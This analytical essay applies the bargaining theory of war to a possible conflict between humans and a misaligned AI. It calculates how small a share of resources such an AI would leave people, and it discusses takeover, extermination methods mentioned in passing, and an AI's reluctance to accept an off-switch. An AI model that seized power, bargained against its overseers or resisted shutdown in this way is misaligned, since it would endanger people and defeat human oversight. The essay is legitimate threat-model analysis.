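# Peace between humans and AI when the human share is too small to live on

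## What does the bargaining theory of war say about conflict between humans and AI?

The bargaining theory of war, developed in political science and economics, treats war as a failure to strike a deal. When two sides fight over land, wealth or power, they use some of it up, so there should be a way of dividing it that both prefer to fighting. The theory tries to explain why they sometimes fail to agree on one. Several writers have recently applied it to a possible conflict between people and a misaligned AI, meaning an AI whose goals differ from those of the people it deals with. Some of them see it as a reason for hope, because even an AI that cared nothing for people would lose something by fighting them, and so would have a reason to settle.

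A settlement here is any division of resources that both sides accept instead of fighting, whether they negotiate it or arrive at it in practice. It can leave people without enough to live on, because it only has to give each side more than that side would get from a war. If people would come out of a war with almost nothing, a settlement that gives them slightly more is an improvement, but it may still not feed them. How much this matters depends on the size of the human share, which can be calculated with a formula from the standard model of bargaining and war.

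### Fearon's model

The model comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which starts from the puzzle of why wars happen when both sides know beforehand that they will lose something by fighting. They could agree in advance on whatever result the war would produce and keep what the fighting would destroy. Each side's expectation of gaining more than it loses doesn't solve the puzzle, because a side with good prospects in a war can use them to demand more in negotiations.

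Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100. If they agree on a split, each keeps their share. If they don't, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so neither will accept less than $30, and any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight. Each person's share can therefore range from $30 to $70, and the width of that range, $40, equals the total they would have spent on fighting.

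Suppose an AI and humanity dispute resources with a total value of 1, and the winner of a war takes all of them. The AI wins with probability p. War costs the AI c_A and the humans c_H, both as fractions of the disputed resources. Each side's fallback is what it expects to get without a settlement. The AI's fallback is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A, or p − c_A. The humans' fallback is 1 − p − c_H.

The humans will not take less than their fallback. The AI will not take less than its own, so the most it will leave to the humans is 1 minus (p − c_A), which is 1 − p + c_A. That is the AI's largest acceptable concession. The human share of the disputed resources can therefore lie anywhere from

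1 − p − c_H to 1 − p + c_A.

The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both sides prefer to war. Its width is the sum of the two sides' costs of war, c_A + c_H, so the range exists as long as war has any cost.

Suppose an AI has a 95% chance of winning a war against humans, and fighting would cause losses equal to 1% of the disputed resources for the AI and 2% for the humans.

| Quantity | Formula | Value (fraction of the disputed resources) |
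|---|---|---|
| AI's fallback | p − c_A | 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94 |
| Humans' fallback, the bottom of the range | 1 − p − c_H | 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 |
| Largest acceptable concession, the top of the range | 1 − p + c_A | 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 |
| Width of the range | c_A + c_H | 0.03 |

Peace is possible here, and it gives the humans between 3% and 6% of what is in dispute. The top of the range depends on the AI's costs, not the humans'. If war became ten times as bad for the humans, raising c_H to 0.2, the AI would still concede no more than 6%. The formula would put the bottom of the range at −15%, so the humans would rather hand over everything than fight. The model doesn't determine where in the range the two sides settle. An AI that could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer would have no reason to give the humans much more than 3%.

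Fearon measures the costs of war relative to what a side stands to gain. If two states see little to gain from beating each other, their costs count as large even when neither expects much damage. Likewise, an AI with little use for the extra resources has a high c_A even if the war would barely hurt it. If it had vast plans for those resources, its c_A would be low even if the war wrecked much of its equipment.

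Peace in the model can still involve a large change in who holds the resources. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, considers the case where the existing division lies outside the bargaining range. At most one side can then prefer war to the existing division, and the other side will give up enough to satisfy it. Suppose the humans begin with all of the disputed resources. An AI with a fallback of 0.94 would rather fight than accept that division. The humans, with a fallback of 0.03, would rather give up 94% than fight, so they lose nearly everything without a war.

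Fearon's result rests on three assumptions. First, there is some true probability that a given side would win, even if nobody knows it exactly. Second, the resources are divisible. Third, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, so each would take half of the prize for certain at least as gladly as an even chance of all or nothing. If either side dislikes risk, the bargaining range, meaning the set of deals both sides prefer to war, is wider still. Fearon defends the third assumption by pointing out that leaders normally want to keep their territory and power, and that few have been willing to stake the existence of their state on a gamble. This defense relies on evidence about human leaders, and the model doesn't rule out an AI that would rather gamble on getting everything than keep a large part for certain. Such an AI might have no bargaining range with anyone.

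### Why wars happen anyway

Wars do occur, and the literature has three standard explanations.

When each side has private information about its own strength or resolve, each can gain by bluffing. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), a survey of the formal theory, shows that a mediator can keep the peace if the sides are unsure only about how much fighting would harm the other. The mediator proposes a division in proportion to military strength, which would give the humans 0.05 in the example above. The survey also shows that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace if the sides are unsure about military strength itself.

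A commitment problem arises when both sides want a deal but it fails because one of them will later have the ability and a reason to break it. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a declining state attacks now because it cannot trust a rising one to keep to today's terms.

The remaining explanation is that some goods can't be divided. Only one prince can take a throne, for example, and if a dispute can be settled in only a few ways, none of them may fall within the bargaining range. Fearon found this less convincing than the other two explanations, since states can usually compensate each other with money or other concessions. Powell (2006) argues that supposed cases of indivisibility are really commitment problems.

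All of these explain how two sides can fail to reach a deal even when there are deals both would prefer to war. They don't address whether a side's share under such a deal would be enough to live on, and most of the argument about AI has also left that question out.

### From states to AI

Much of the case for expecting compromise comes from the AI researcher Matthew Barnett. He set it out in April 2024 in the comments on a forum post, Leong (2024), *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, which shared the philosopher Leonard Dung's paper of the same name. Dung argues that AI will probably be built with goals of its own, that taking power from humanity would serve many such goals, and that humanity will therefore lose power permanently, perhaps by 2100.

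Barnett answered that this argument would also predict conflicts that don't happen. Plenty of agents have goals that differ from everyone else's and do not try to conquer the world. One could pick out a group of people who together hold more than 99% of the world's wealth, and that group does not seize the rest. In Barnett's view, powerful groups are restrained mainly because war is costly, risky and wasteful compared with trade, and only secondarily because they share values with their neighbours. Standard economic models treat people as if they cared nothing for strangers, yet these models rarely predict war as the normal state of affairs. So the fact that an AI does not share human values is not, on its own, a reason to expect war.

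Barnett supported this by comparing AI with genetically engineered humans and human minds copied onto computers. Most people Barnett had spoken to predicted that these newcomers would trade and compromise with ordinary people rather than try to overpower them, even if they became far more capable. They said the difference from AI was that the newcomers would share human values. Barnett replied that the economic models do not rely on shared values, and that their assumptions also hold when differences in power are large.

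Barnett is right that a bargaining range exists. The derivation doesn't require the two sides to be equally strong or to wish each other well. But their relative power affects p, the AI's chance of winning, and p determines where the range lies. With the costs from the example, the model predicts peace whether p is 0.5, 0.95 or 0.99, but the humans' share shrinks as p rises. At p = 0.5, they would get between 0.48 and 0.51 of the disputed resources. At p = 0.95, they would get between 0.03 and 0.06. At p = 0.99, they would get at most 0.02, and they would accept a share of zero rather than fight.

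The computer scientist Wei Dai, replying in the same thread, doubted that the theory deserved so much trust. The simplest model predicts that rational sides will settle, yet people still fight, and Dai found no consensus among economists on which richer model best explains why. In Dai's simple example of how a war could start, the AI puts its chance of winning at 99% and the humans put theirs at 50%. With the costs used above, the AI would insist on at least 0.98 of the resources and the humans on at least 0.48, which adds up to more than the total available. Barnett granted that human irrationality could cause a war but did not think this the likeliest outcome. Dai also worried that AIs would keep the peace for a while and dispossess people later, when they had grown stronger.

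The exchanges between Barnett and Dai partly inspired a fuller treatment by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (*AI and Society*, 2025). Goldstein uses Fearon's model but is more pessimistic than Barnett. The model predicts peace only if the two sides agree on their chances of winning and can trust each other to keep a bargain, and Goldstein expects both conditions to fail unusually often between humans and AIs.

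Humans and AIs would find it hard to agree on each side's chances of winning a war because they would have little evidence to go on. Scores on AI benchmarks do not translate into chances of victory. No human–AI war has taken place, and one might depend on control of computer networks and involve weapons that work against only one side. Goldstein concedes that this uncertainty would not matter much if both sides were uncertain in the same way. But humans and AIs may weigh the same evidence very differently, and many people may go on regarding AIs as tools that cannot be party to a conflict or an agreement. Such people would in effect put the human chance of winning at 100% and see no one to bargain with. An AI could correct them by showing what it can do, but the demonstration might give away its advantage or do serious harm.

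Goldstein's argument about trust is stronger, because it would hold even if both sides knew everything. AI systems are likely to keep improving, perhaps in sudden jumps and perhaps by improving themselves. Humans who make a deal can foresee that the AI will later be able to demand better terms, which gives them a reason to attack while they still can, and gives the AI a reason to strike before they do. Some of the things the two sides would most want to bargain over make this worse, because letting an AI improve itself makes it stronger and having it accept an off-switch makes it weaker. Neither concession has an obvious halfway point that would leave the balance of power unchanged.

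Goldstein adds that humans and AIs may lack focal points, which are obvious limits, such as a coastline or the ban on nuclear weapons, that human enemies have observed without discussing them. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, so humans could not offer to spare these in return for the same treatment. This matters more for how far a war would spread than for whether it would start.

Goldstein models the costs of war a little differently. War destroys a fraction d of the resources and the winner takes the rest, so the AI can expect p(1 − d) from fighting and the humans (1 − p)(1 − d). One passage in the manuscript mistakenly gives these two values as the ends of the bargaining range. With an even chance of winning and a fifth of the resources destroyed, both equal 0.4, so the range would be a single point. The human share can actually run from (1 − p)(1 − d) to 1 − p(1 − d), which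 is 0.4 to 0.6 in this example and consistent with Fearon's model.

Goldstein's analysis covers only AI systems of roughly human-level power, whether a single agent or many acting together. Much weaker systems would pose little danger. Bargaining models would be uninformative about much stronger ones, as they are about people who step on ant-hills, because the costs of a conflict fall as the gap in power grows. In Fearon's terms, p approaches 1 and c_A approaches 0. Slantchev points out that even a side certain to lose keeps some bargaining power, because its opponent would rather avoid the cost of beating it. A bargaining range therefore still exists at p = 1, but the most humans can hope for is c_A, which is 1% of the disputed resources in the example and shrinks if the AI's cost of winning falls. Goldstein calls human-level power a wide middle but also expects AI capabilities to grow fast,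 so AIs may not stay in that middle for long.

### Avoiding war, staying alive and living well

Barnett and Goldstein disagree about how likely peace is. The value of peace to the people living under it is a separate question, and it can be judged by three standards.

A settlement avoids war if both sides prefer it to their fallbacks. It keeps the people concerned alive if the human share is at least the subsistence share, m, the smallest share of the disputed resources they can survive on. It lets them live well if they get much more than m and are also treated decently.

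Barnett made a similar distinction in the 2024 thread, complaining that the word "disempowerment" covers two very different futures. In one, humans receive less than 1% of world income but enjoy a high standard of living and are generally treated well. In the other, they live in permanent poverty and oppression. Barnett thought the first was more or less the default and found it acceptable. Dung answered that the word, as used in the paper, meant something close to the second, or extinction. Both futures are compatible with peace. The comfortable one also requires a world income so large that less than 1% of it keeps everyone in comfort, which does not follow from Fearon's model.

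The model implies only that the two sides will avoid war, and only when private information and commitment problems do not prevent an agreement. Fearon's line from 0 to 1 does not mark the point below which people starve. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a later formal model, also allows humans to fall below their baseline while an agreement is in force, if the AI has enough bargaining power. In the running example, any human share between 0.03 and 0.06 of the disputed resources would avoid a war, but if m is greater than 0.06, the AI would not concede a share large enough to keep all of those people alive.

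## When is the most a stronger side will concede less than people need to live?

An AI that prefers peace to war will still concede only a limited share to avoid war. If the most it will concede is less than the subsistence share, m, people cannot live on what they get.

An AI that cares only about how much it holds will accept a human share x of the disputed resources only if x is at most 1 − p + c_A, its largest acceptable concession, or ceiling for short. The humans stay alive only if x ≥ m. Some x can satisfy both requirements only if

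m ≤ 1 − p + c_A.

This is the subsistence condition. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* derives a condition of the same form for a higher standard, the share that leaves humans as well off as they were before AI.

When the condition holds, a settlement at the ceiling keeps everyone alive, but the two sides may settle lower. Peace guarantees survival only if m is at most the bottom of the bargaining range, 1 − p − c_H. In the running example, the range goes from 0.03 to 0.06 of the disputed resources. If m is 0.02, people can live on any settlement in the range. If m is 0.05, their survival depends on how well they bargain, and if m is 0.10, no settlement in the range is enough to keep them all alive.

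### The condition in numbers

In the running example, the AI has a 95% chance of winning and war costs it 1% of the disputed resources, so it expects 0.94 from fighting and will concede at most 0.06. If people need a share of m = 0.10 to live, the AI will refuse to concede that much. Both sides would still prefer a smaller human share, such as 0.04, to a war. If needs rise in proportion to numbers, a share of 0.04 keeps 40% of the people alive, and 0.06 keeps only 60% alive. Most of the 0.06 comes from the AI's risk of losing, which accounts for 0.05. The AI would concede up to 0.10 if its chance of winning fell to 91%, or if its cost of war rose to 5%.

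Now suppose the AI's chance of winning is 0.999 and its cost of war is 0.001. The most it will concede drops to 0.002, a fiftieth of what people need. Its risk of losing and its cost of war each contribute 0.001, so a tenfold increase in either would raise the maximum only to 0.011.

The third case keeps these odds and costs but makes the disputed total so large that m is one billionth. The ceiling of 0.002 is then two million times what people need. The humans would fare no better in a war, so the whole difference comes from the smaller m. An m this small is plausible if the dispute is over everything an AI could eventually reach in space. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an informal set of estimates, puts the delay from keeping people alive during an AI's industrial expansion at probably less than a month. The AI would lose well under a billionth of its long-run resources to that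 delay.

A larger total can also shrink c_A, however, because c_A is a fraction of the same total. Let N be the amount of resources people need, K the amount a war would cost the AI, and T the total in dispute. Then m = N/T and c_A = K/T, and multiplying the subsistence condition by T gives

N ≤ (1 − p)T + K.

If the AI has some chance of losing, a larger T helps people because the AI has more to lose. With p = 0.999 and T a billion times N, the AI's expected loss from possible defeat is a million times what people need. If the AI is certain to win, the term with T disappears and the condition becomes N ≤ K. The AI will then concede enough for people to live on only if it would lose at least that much by fighting, however large the universe is.

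| Case | p | c_A | m | Largest acceptable concession | Can everyone live on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.06 | No |
| AI almost certain to win | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.002 | No |
| Same odds and costs, vast total | 0.999 | 0.001 | one billionth | 0.002 | Yes |
| AI certain to win, vast total, war costs it half of what people need | 1 | half a billionth | one billionth | half a billionth | No |

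A vast total of resources can still help people facing an AI that is certain to win, if the AI's losses from war grow with the total. Delay causes such losses, because the universe is expanding and an AI that starts later reaches less of it. If a war would delay the AI's expansion for longer than keeping people alive would, the AI does better by leaving them enough to live on, even though it would win.

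### Dillon's bound

Charles Dillon, who has written about whether people might go hungry in a world with human-level AI, reaches the case of near-certain AI victory more directly, in a response to Barnett's argument for expecting compromise. Dillon considers an AI that competes with humanity for resources and can exterminate it, though with some losses of its own. Dillon grants that conflict usually leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would, and accepts for the sake of argument that the two sides will probably negotiate.

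If negotiation fails, the AI can exterminate people and take what they have, so it has no selfish reason to concede more than it would lose by exterminating them. Dillon thinks that loss may be small, since an AI could spread dangerous pathogens, poison the water supply or destroy food supplies for a long period. Each of these would use far fewer resources than people need to live, even if they resisted strongly. By comparison, Dillon estimates that housing alone for the present population would take roughly 5% of the world's land. Dillon concludes that even if negotiation is likely, that does not justify building AI faster at a higher risk of misalignment.

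In the notation used here, Dillon's bound is x ≤ c_A, the most the AI will concede when p = 1. The bound also holds for lower values of p if the cost of exterminating people includes the risk of failing, because an AI that fights gives up 1 − p + c_A, on average, compared with owning everything. So the bound follows from Dillon's premises, but whether that cost is really smaller than people's needs remains in doubt.

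Barnett's case does not require the human share to be large. The comfortable future on less than 1% of world income, described in the thread under Leong's post, amounts to a claim that m will be small. Dillon is measuring against the resources available now, most of which people already use, while Barnett is measuring against those of a much richer world. Dillon allows that extremely fast growth in material production would change the calculation. But if the AI is certain to win, growth answers the objection only if it reduces the resources a person needs or increases what the AI would lose by going to war.

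Barnett also told Dillon that if transformative AI arrives this century, there is around a 5% chance that misaligned AI will directly cause human extinction. Dillon thought even that was a lot to risk. The estimate doesn't cover how many people would have enough to eat in the other 95% of cases.

### How far the ceiling could rise

For each percentage point that the AI's chance of winning falls, the most it will concede rises by one percentage point of the disputed resources. *Agenda*, a proposal for institutions through which people could trade with misaligned AIs, gives the example of an AI that puts its chance of taking over the world at 20% and offers its developers an 80/20 split. The developers then reveal countermeasures it had not considered. The AI lowers its estimate to 5%, and the split shifts in the developers' favour. In another example, an AI that is 99.9% sure of winning asks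 for 99.9% of the reachable universe and leaves people the rest. These splits reflect only the odds of winning, and the most each AI would concede is higher by c_A.

The ceiling on what the AI will concede depends partly on its own estimate of its chances. If people become more confident in theirs but the AI's estimate stays the same, they will demand more without the AI conceding more. Dillon expects a superhuman AI to have little doubt about what humans can do, which would keep this part of the ceiling low. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on whether AI could end wars between rising and declining powers, argues, like Slantchev, that even a nearly certain winner would rather settle, but on terms that reflect its overwhelming advantage. With m = 0.10 and c_A = 0.01, such terms would keep everyone alive only if the AI thought it had at least a 9% chance of losing.

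Allies could create that much doubt. Barnett argued in the 2024 thread that the ability needed to take over the world rises with the general level of technology. A gun gives its owner little power over people who also have guns, and a very capable AI would face many others with a stake in preventing a takeover. Barnett did not expect a war to have all the humans on one side and all the AIs on the other. If AIs allied with humans reduced the hostile AI's chance of winning from 0.95 to 0.85 and raised its losses from war from 0.01 to 0.03, the most it would concede would triple, from 0.06 to 0.18.

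But the humans have to divide that 0.18 with their allies. If the allies take more than 0.08, people are again left with less than 0.10. If the allies take more than 0.12, people get less than the 0.06 that was the most they could have hoped for alone. Having many AIs also doesn't ensure that any will side with humans. Dillon's argument applies just as well if many AIs form a bloc against humans, or if humanity's AI allies are badly outmatched in a war.

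Rivalry between AIs can also help people even if no AI forms a military alliance with them. Thompson (2025) models superintelligent AIs that aim to acquire as much as they can, and finds that competition restrains them when humans can flee from one to another. Even an AI with no rivals benefits from what humans produce, so it has a reason not to take everything. In Fearon's terms, c_A is higher because the AI loses output when it kills people or drives them away. This protection is only as large as the output the AI would lose, and people benefit from the competition only if they can leave.

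The power to destroy contested resources raises the ceiling too. In Goldstein's version of the model, where war destroys a fraction d of the resources, the ceiling is 1 − p(1 − d). For this to reach m, d must be at least

(p + m − 1)/p.

If people need a tenth of the resources to live (m = 0.10), the AI will concede that much only if war would destroy at least about 5.3% of the resources when its chance of winning is 0.95, or about 9.9% when it is 0.999. At p = 1, where people are certain to lose, the formula reduces to d ≥ m, so they must be able to destroy at least the fraction they need to live on.

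Dillon doubted that people could credibly threaten this. If the AIs were spread too widely to be switched off, Dillon thought, even using every nuclear weapon on Earth for sabotage would not destroy enough. The threat also works only on an AI that minds the losses. *Freeing Thucydides* notes an exception, which it considers contrived, for agents that value each other's losses for their own sake. For such agents the destruction is partly a gain, so there may be no bargain that both prefer to war.

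So far, much of the value that wars destroy has been in people themselves. *AGI and war* makes this point against analogies, like Barnett's, with powerful people who leave the powerless alone. At present, most of the value of production goes to human workers, with smaller parts going to natural resources and equipment, so a conqueror who kills the population loses much of what there was to win. If half of the value in dispute would vanish if people died, then with p = 0.95 the AI's ceiling would be 0.525, far above an m of 0.10. Once machines can do the same work, only the physical damage counts. If that is 1%, the ceiling falls to just under 0.06, which is below m. Peace between unequal human groups is therefore weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because the stronger side has held back partly out of need for the weaker side's labour.

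### Why an AI might give more than it has to

The ceiling is the most that an AI will give up to avoid a war, on the assumption that it values only its own share. An AI that cared slightly about people could leave them more. Let v be the fraction of the disputed resources that it would sacrifice to keep them alive, and suppose they all die if it wins a war. A settlement they can live on is then worth 1 − x + v to the AI. A war is worth p − c_A + (1 − p)v, because people also survive if they win. The ceiling becomes

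1 − p + c_A + pv.

In the running example with m = 0.10, v must be at least 0.042, which is a substantial degree of care. If m is one billionth, a v of one billionth is enough, even if the AI is certain to win a war and would lose nothing by fighting.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* applies this kind of reasoning to a world in which misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power without trading for it. A purely selfish AI in that position would concede nothing. The essay nonetheless estimates that, on average, about half of the people alive would die, and that human extinction is about 25% likely. These estimates rest on an 85% guess that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared a little or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, paid them to. The essay gives about a 70% chance that such a motive exists and is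 enough to prevent mass death from industrial expansion. It calls the topic very speculative, and its numbers are personal guesses.

A weak motive to spare people might fail to save them for several reasons. An impatient AI could regard even a month's delay as a large loss. If several AIs were racing to expand, any one that spared people might fall behind. An AI could also never get around to such a minor priority, as often happens in human organisations. And a motive this weak would do little to protect people if killing them made the takeover more likely to succeed.

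A commenter objected that an AI that cares slightly about humans won't necessarily give up a small share of its resources for them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, a billionth of the reachable galaxies may still be a whole galaxy, and an AI that liked a living Earth a little would sacrifice it if it liked another galaxy more. The reply was that "slight caring" here meant being willing to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of all resources, and that most people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Another commenter thought a superintelligence was unlikely to share this human trait.

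The reply makes the estimate consistent, but the uncertainty is now in the 85%, which has to be the chance that an AI would give up a fixed fraction of everything it could have. An AI that chose between galaxies the way the shopper chooses between fruit would have a v far below one billionth, and people could expect at most 1 − p + c_A from it.

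## Would people accept a settlement they cannot live on, or fight?

In the bargaining model, each additional unit of resources is worth the same to the humans. They should therefore accept 0.06 of the disputed resources, since a war would give them only 0.03 on average. But people who need 0.10 to stay alive would starve on either share, so 0.06 is no better for them than 0.03.

Suppose the humans live if their share is at least m, die if it is smaller, and want only the best chance of living. In the running example with m = 0.10, the AI would concede at most 0.06, so accepting its offer means certain death. The humans fight instead, because war gives them a 5% chance of survival. If they won, they would hold everything left after the fighting, which is far more than 0.10. The AI could prevent the war by conceding 0.10, but that would leave it with 0.90, and it expects 0.94 from fighting.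 The bargaining range is therefore empty, even though both sides lose something in a war.

The same thing happens whenever m is greater than 1 − p + c_A and the humans have any chance of winning. If the winners would have enough to live on, the humans' own cost of war no longer matters. For example, raising that cost from 0.02 to 0.2 no longer makes them willing to hand over everything.

The threshold violates Fearon's assumption that neither side prefers a gamble to a certain share of the same average size. The people in the example have no taste for gambling and would take a certain 0.10 over any war, but they prefer the 5% chance because the only certain outcome on offer kills them. The threshold also makes the mediator's proposal in Baliga and Sjöström's survey fail. The mediator proposes dividing resources in proportion to military strength, which works only if a side values its first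 units of resources at least as much as its later ones.

In the standard model, a side that knows exactly what its opponent wants will always concede enough to avoid a war, however much that is. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, objects that this gives a strange account of 1939. Britain fought after becoming increasingly confident that it was unwilling to concede what Hitler wanted, not because it was unsure how much would satisfy him. People below the threshold would be in a similar position. They have a reason to keep talking while they are unsure how much the AI will concede, but they lose that reason once they learn it will concede only 0.06.

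### Survival as an indivisible good

The empty range resembles a dispute over an indivisible good, because survival cannot be divided even though the resources it depends on can. *The desperation threshold* (Du Buisson de Courson, 2026), a thesis on decisions in poverty, gives the example of rent, where a tenant who pays 90% can still face eviction and only the full amount secures a home.

Fearon suggested compensation, taking turns and drawing lots as ways around indivisibility. Compensation doesn't help here, because anything people could live on would count towards their share, and the AI won't concede any more. Taking turns fails too, since people need food every year. That leaves drawing lots, which Fearon noted Mafia bosses have used to allocate construction contracts among families.

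Powell makes the lottery into a general argument. A war over an indivisible territory works like a lottery in which each side wins with some probability and the fighting destroys part of the prize. If the two sides instead drew lots with the same odds as the war, nothing would be destroyed. So there is always an agreement that both prefer to war, even if the good is indivisible or the sides like risk.

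The humans and the AI can do better still, because the humans don't need the whole prize. Suppose the humans receive 0.10 of the resources with probability q and otherwise nothing. Their chance of survival is q, so they prefer this lottery to war if q is above 0.05. The AI keeps 1 − 0.10q on average and prefers the lottery if that is more than 0.94, which is true when q is below 0.60. So both sides prefer the lottery to war for any q between 0.05 and 0.60.

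| Outcome | AI's expected fraction of the disputed resources | Humans' chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.94 | 5% |
| Settlement at 0.06 | 0.94 | 0% |
| Settlement at 0.10 | 0.90 | 100% |
| Lottery for everything, with the odds of war | 0.95 | 5% |
| Lottery for 0.10, q = 0.05 | 0.995 | 5% |
| Lottery for 0.10, q = 0.30 | 0.97 | 30% |
| Lottery for 0.10, q = 0.60 | 0.94 | 60% |

At q = 0.60, the AI gives up 0.06 on average, which is the largest concession it would accept. A guaranteed share of that size would save nobody in this version of the example, but the lottery gives the humans twelve times the chance of survival they would have in a war. In general, q can range from 1 − p to (1 − p + c_A)/m. If the AI's chance of winning is 0.999 and its cost of war is 0.001, the range is only 0.1% to 2%.

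Whichever side loses the lottery would rather fight than accept the result. If the humans lose, they face certain death, whereas a war gives them a 5% chance of living. If the AI loses, it has to hand over 0.10 and keep 0.90, but it could expect 0.94 from a war. Both sides can foresee this, so agreeing to the lottery doesn't avert the war.

Powell compares such an agreement to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the expense of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. Powell therefore counts indivisibility as a commitment problem. The lottery would hold only if losing the draw reduced the loser's chance of winning a war, to zero for the humans or to below 0.91 for the AI. An outside power able to punish either side for breaking its word could achieve this. Without one, Powell's correction does not change the prediction of war, but it identifies enforcement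 as a remedy, which an indivisible good would not seem to have.

### Who lives on a share that is too small for everyone

The example so far assumes that either everyone survives or everyone dies. If total need is instead proportional to population, a share of 0.06 can keep up to 60% of people alive, depending on how they divide it. With equal rations, each person would get 60% of what they need, and everyone would die if the threshold is sharp. Giving full rations to 60% of people would keep them alive but leave the other 40% with nothing. Fewer could survive if part of the need is for things people share, such as a power grid. If shared systems took a fixed 0.04 of the 0.10 needed, a share of 0.06 would leave 0.02 for individual needs, enough for only a third of the population.

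Choosing the survivors by lot reopens the bargaining range. Before the draw, each person has a 60% chance of living under a settlement that gives humans a share of 0.06, compared with 5% in a war. A share of 0.005 feeds one person in twenty, so it gives each person the same chance as fighting. Everyone would therefore prefer any share between 0.005 and 0.06 to war, as long as they decide before the draw. The AI would also have a reason to keep the agreement, because conceding any guaranteed share below 0.06 leaves it better off than fighting.

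The commitment problem is now among the humans. The 40% who lose the draw will die, so for them any chance of winning a war is better than accepting the result. If their chance of beating the AI were proportional to their numbers, it would be 2%. They might do better to attack the other 60%, who are much weaker than the AI and hold the food. Powell describes a similar mechanism inside states, where factions that cannot commit to a way of dividing the country's resources can cause a war that a united country would have avoided.

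It is also unclear who would negotiate for the excluded 40%. If people already knew who would receive food, a majority vote could approve the settlement with 60% in favour, while a rule requiring everyone's consent would block it, even though people's needs and their odds in war would be the same in both cases. Fearon's model can't show this difference because it treats each side as a single decision-maker, which Baliga and Sjöström list as one of their survey's simplifications. Any prediction that humanity would fight or settle therefore depends on institutions that the model leaves out.

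### Evidence from people near subsistence

*Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer 1995) models contestants who, with nobody to enforce rules, divide their effort between using the resources they hold and fighting to defend them or take more. This anarchy can last only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, so that a somewhat stronger contestant doesn't take nearly everything, and if incomes exceed a viability minimum. A misaligned AI that left people below that minimum would violate the second condition, and if it were also much stronger than they are, it might well violate the first.

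The model is meant to apply widely, and the later chapter version, Hirshleifer (2009), *Anarchy and its breakdown*, gives examples ranging from international struggles over resources to elephant seals fighting for mates. In Hirshleifer's account, anarchy can break down into hierarchy instead of desperate war, and for people facing an AI, hierarchy could mean submission. Hausken (2006), *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, reaches the opposite result about stability by treating each contestant as a group whose members would rather leave the fighting to others. A mixture of fighting and production then remains stable even when fighting is highly decisive and each member has strict income needs, though it becomes easier to disturb. Humanity looks more like Hausken's groups than like Hirshleifer's single contestants.

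Hirshleifer wrote that as incomes fall "it comes to a choice between fighting and starving", but did not model that choice explicitly. Grossman and Mendoza (2002), in *Scarcity and Appropriative Competition*, found it surprisingly hard to formalise. When resources are scarce people need them more, but there is also less to seize, and under common assumptions the two effects cancel out. Their solution was to make each person's chance of surviving to the next period depend on consumption. The chance is zero at the threshold of starvation, rises steeply just above it and then levels off. In a large population, the fraction of time and effort that each person spends on competing for resources is

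(a + E × s′(E) × V) / g,

up to a maximum of 1. Here E is the amount of resources per person, s′(E) is how much a little more consumption improves the chance of survival, and V is how much better it is to survive than to die. The constants a and g are the weights people put on consumption and leisure. Grossman and Mendoza assume that E × s′(E) grows as resources become scarcer, so effort shifts towards seizing them, until people do nothing else.

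A better future makes this competition more intense, because it raises V. If people expect AI to bring great abundance to anyone who lives to see it, they would have more reason to fight over food now than if they had little to look forward to. If resources are scarce enough now, the extra competition can leave people worse off overall than if they had expected less.

These results don't apply directly to a war with an AI. The people in Grossman and Mendoza's model are identical, so nobody faces a far stronger opponent, and all of them have enough to stand some chance of surviving. Their competition can be a peaceful scramble as well as a violent struggle. Grossman and Mendoza's historical examples include premodern China, where periodic famines led to intense competition for resources. This is better support for the prediction that hungry people will struggle with each other over a share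 that is too small than for the prediction that they will attack the AI.

### The desperation threshold

Researchers have separately studied whether individuals take more risks when they cannot meet their needs, using an idea from the study of animal foraging. A small bird in winter has to find enough food by dusk to survive the night. It should use a safe feeding place that offers just enough, but if the safe place offers too little, it should try a riskier one, even if that has less food on average.

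In *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?*, De Courson and Nettle (2021) applied this reasoning to people with a "desperation threshold", a level of resources below which it is extremely damaging to fall. People in their model can cooperate, steal or keep to themselves. Stealing loses resources on average, because thieves who are caught are punished, but it offers a chance of a large immediate gain. It is the best choice only for people at or below the threshold. People just above it should be especially cautious, because they have the most to lose. In the AI example, people with a share of 0.11 should therefore be very reluctant to fight, while people with 0.09 should be ready to risk almost anything.

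Radkani, Holton and colleagues (2023), in *Desperation and inequality increase stealing*, tested the idea in four online experiments with 1,000 British and American adults in total. Participants played in sets of eight, and in each round they chose to cooperate, steal or work alone. They earned points that were converted into money, with a cash penalty for each round they spent below a threshold. In the first experiment, the odds of stealing were 2.6 times as high below the threshold as above it. Players below it might have been reacting to earlier losses, so later experiments added a version of the game with no penalty. In the third experiment, having fewer than 200 points multiplied the odds of stealing by 3.3 when 200 was the threshold, and made no difference when it wasn't. Players stole even though a theft was as likely to fail as to succeed, and failure lost them 15 or 30 points while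 success gained them 10.

The experiments gave less support to the model's other predictions. The model implies that harsher punishment should not deter people below the threshold, who have little left to lose. If that were true of people facing starvation, an AI could not deter them from fighting by threatening reprisals. In the experiment, however, the harsher penalty seemed to reduce stealing, although the evidence was weak, and the threshold made no clear difference to the effect. Inequality increased theft only in the early rounds of the fourth experiment, and that evidence was also weak. The most anyone could win in these games was about £4, so the results show that people respond to an artificial threshold, but not what people would do to stay alive.

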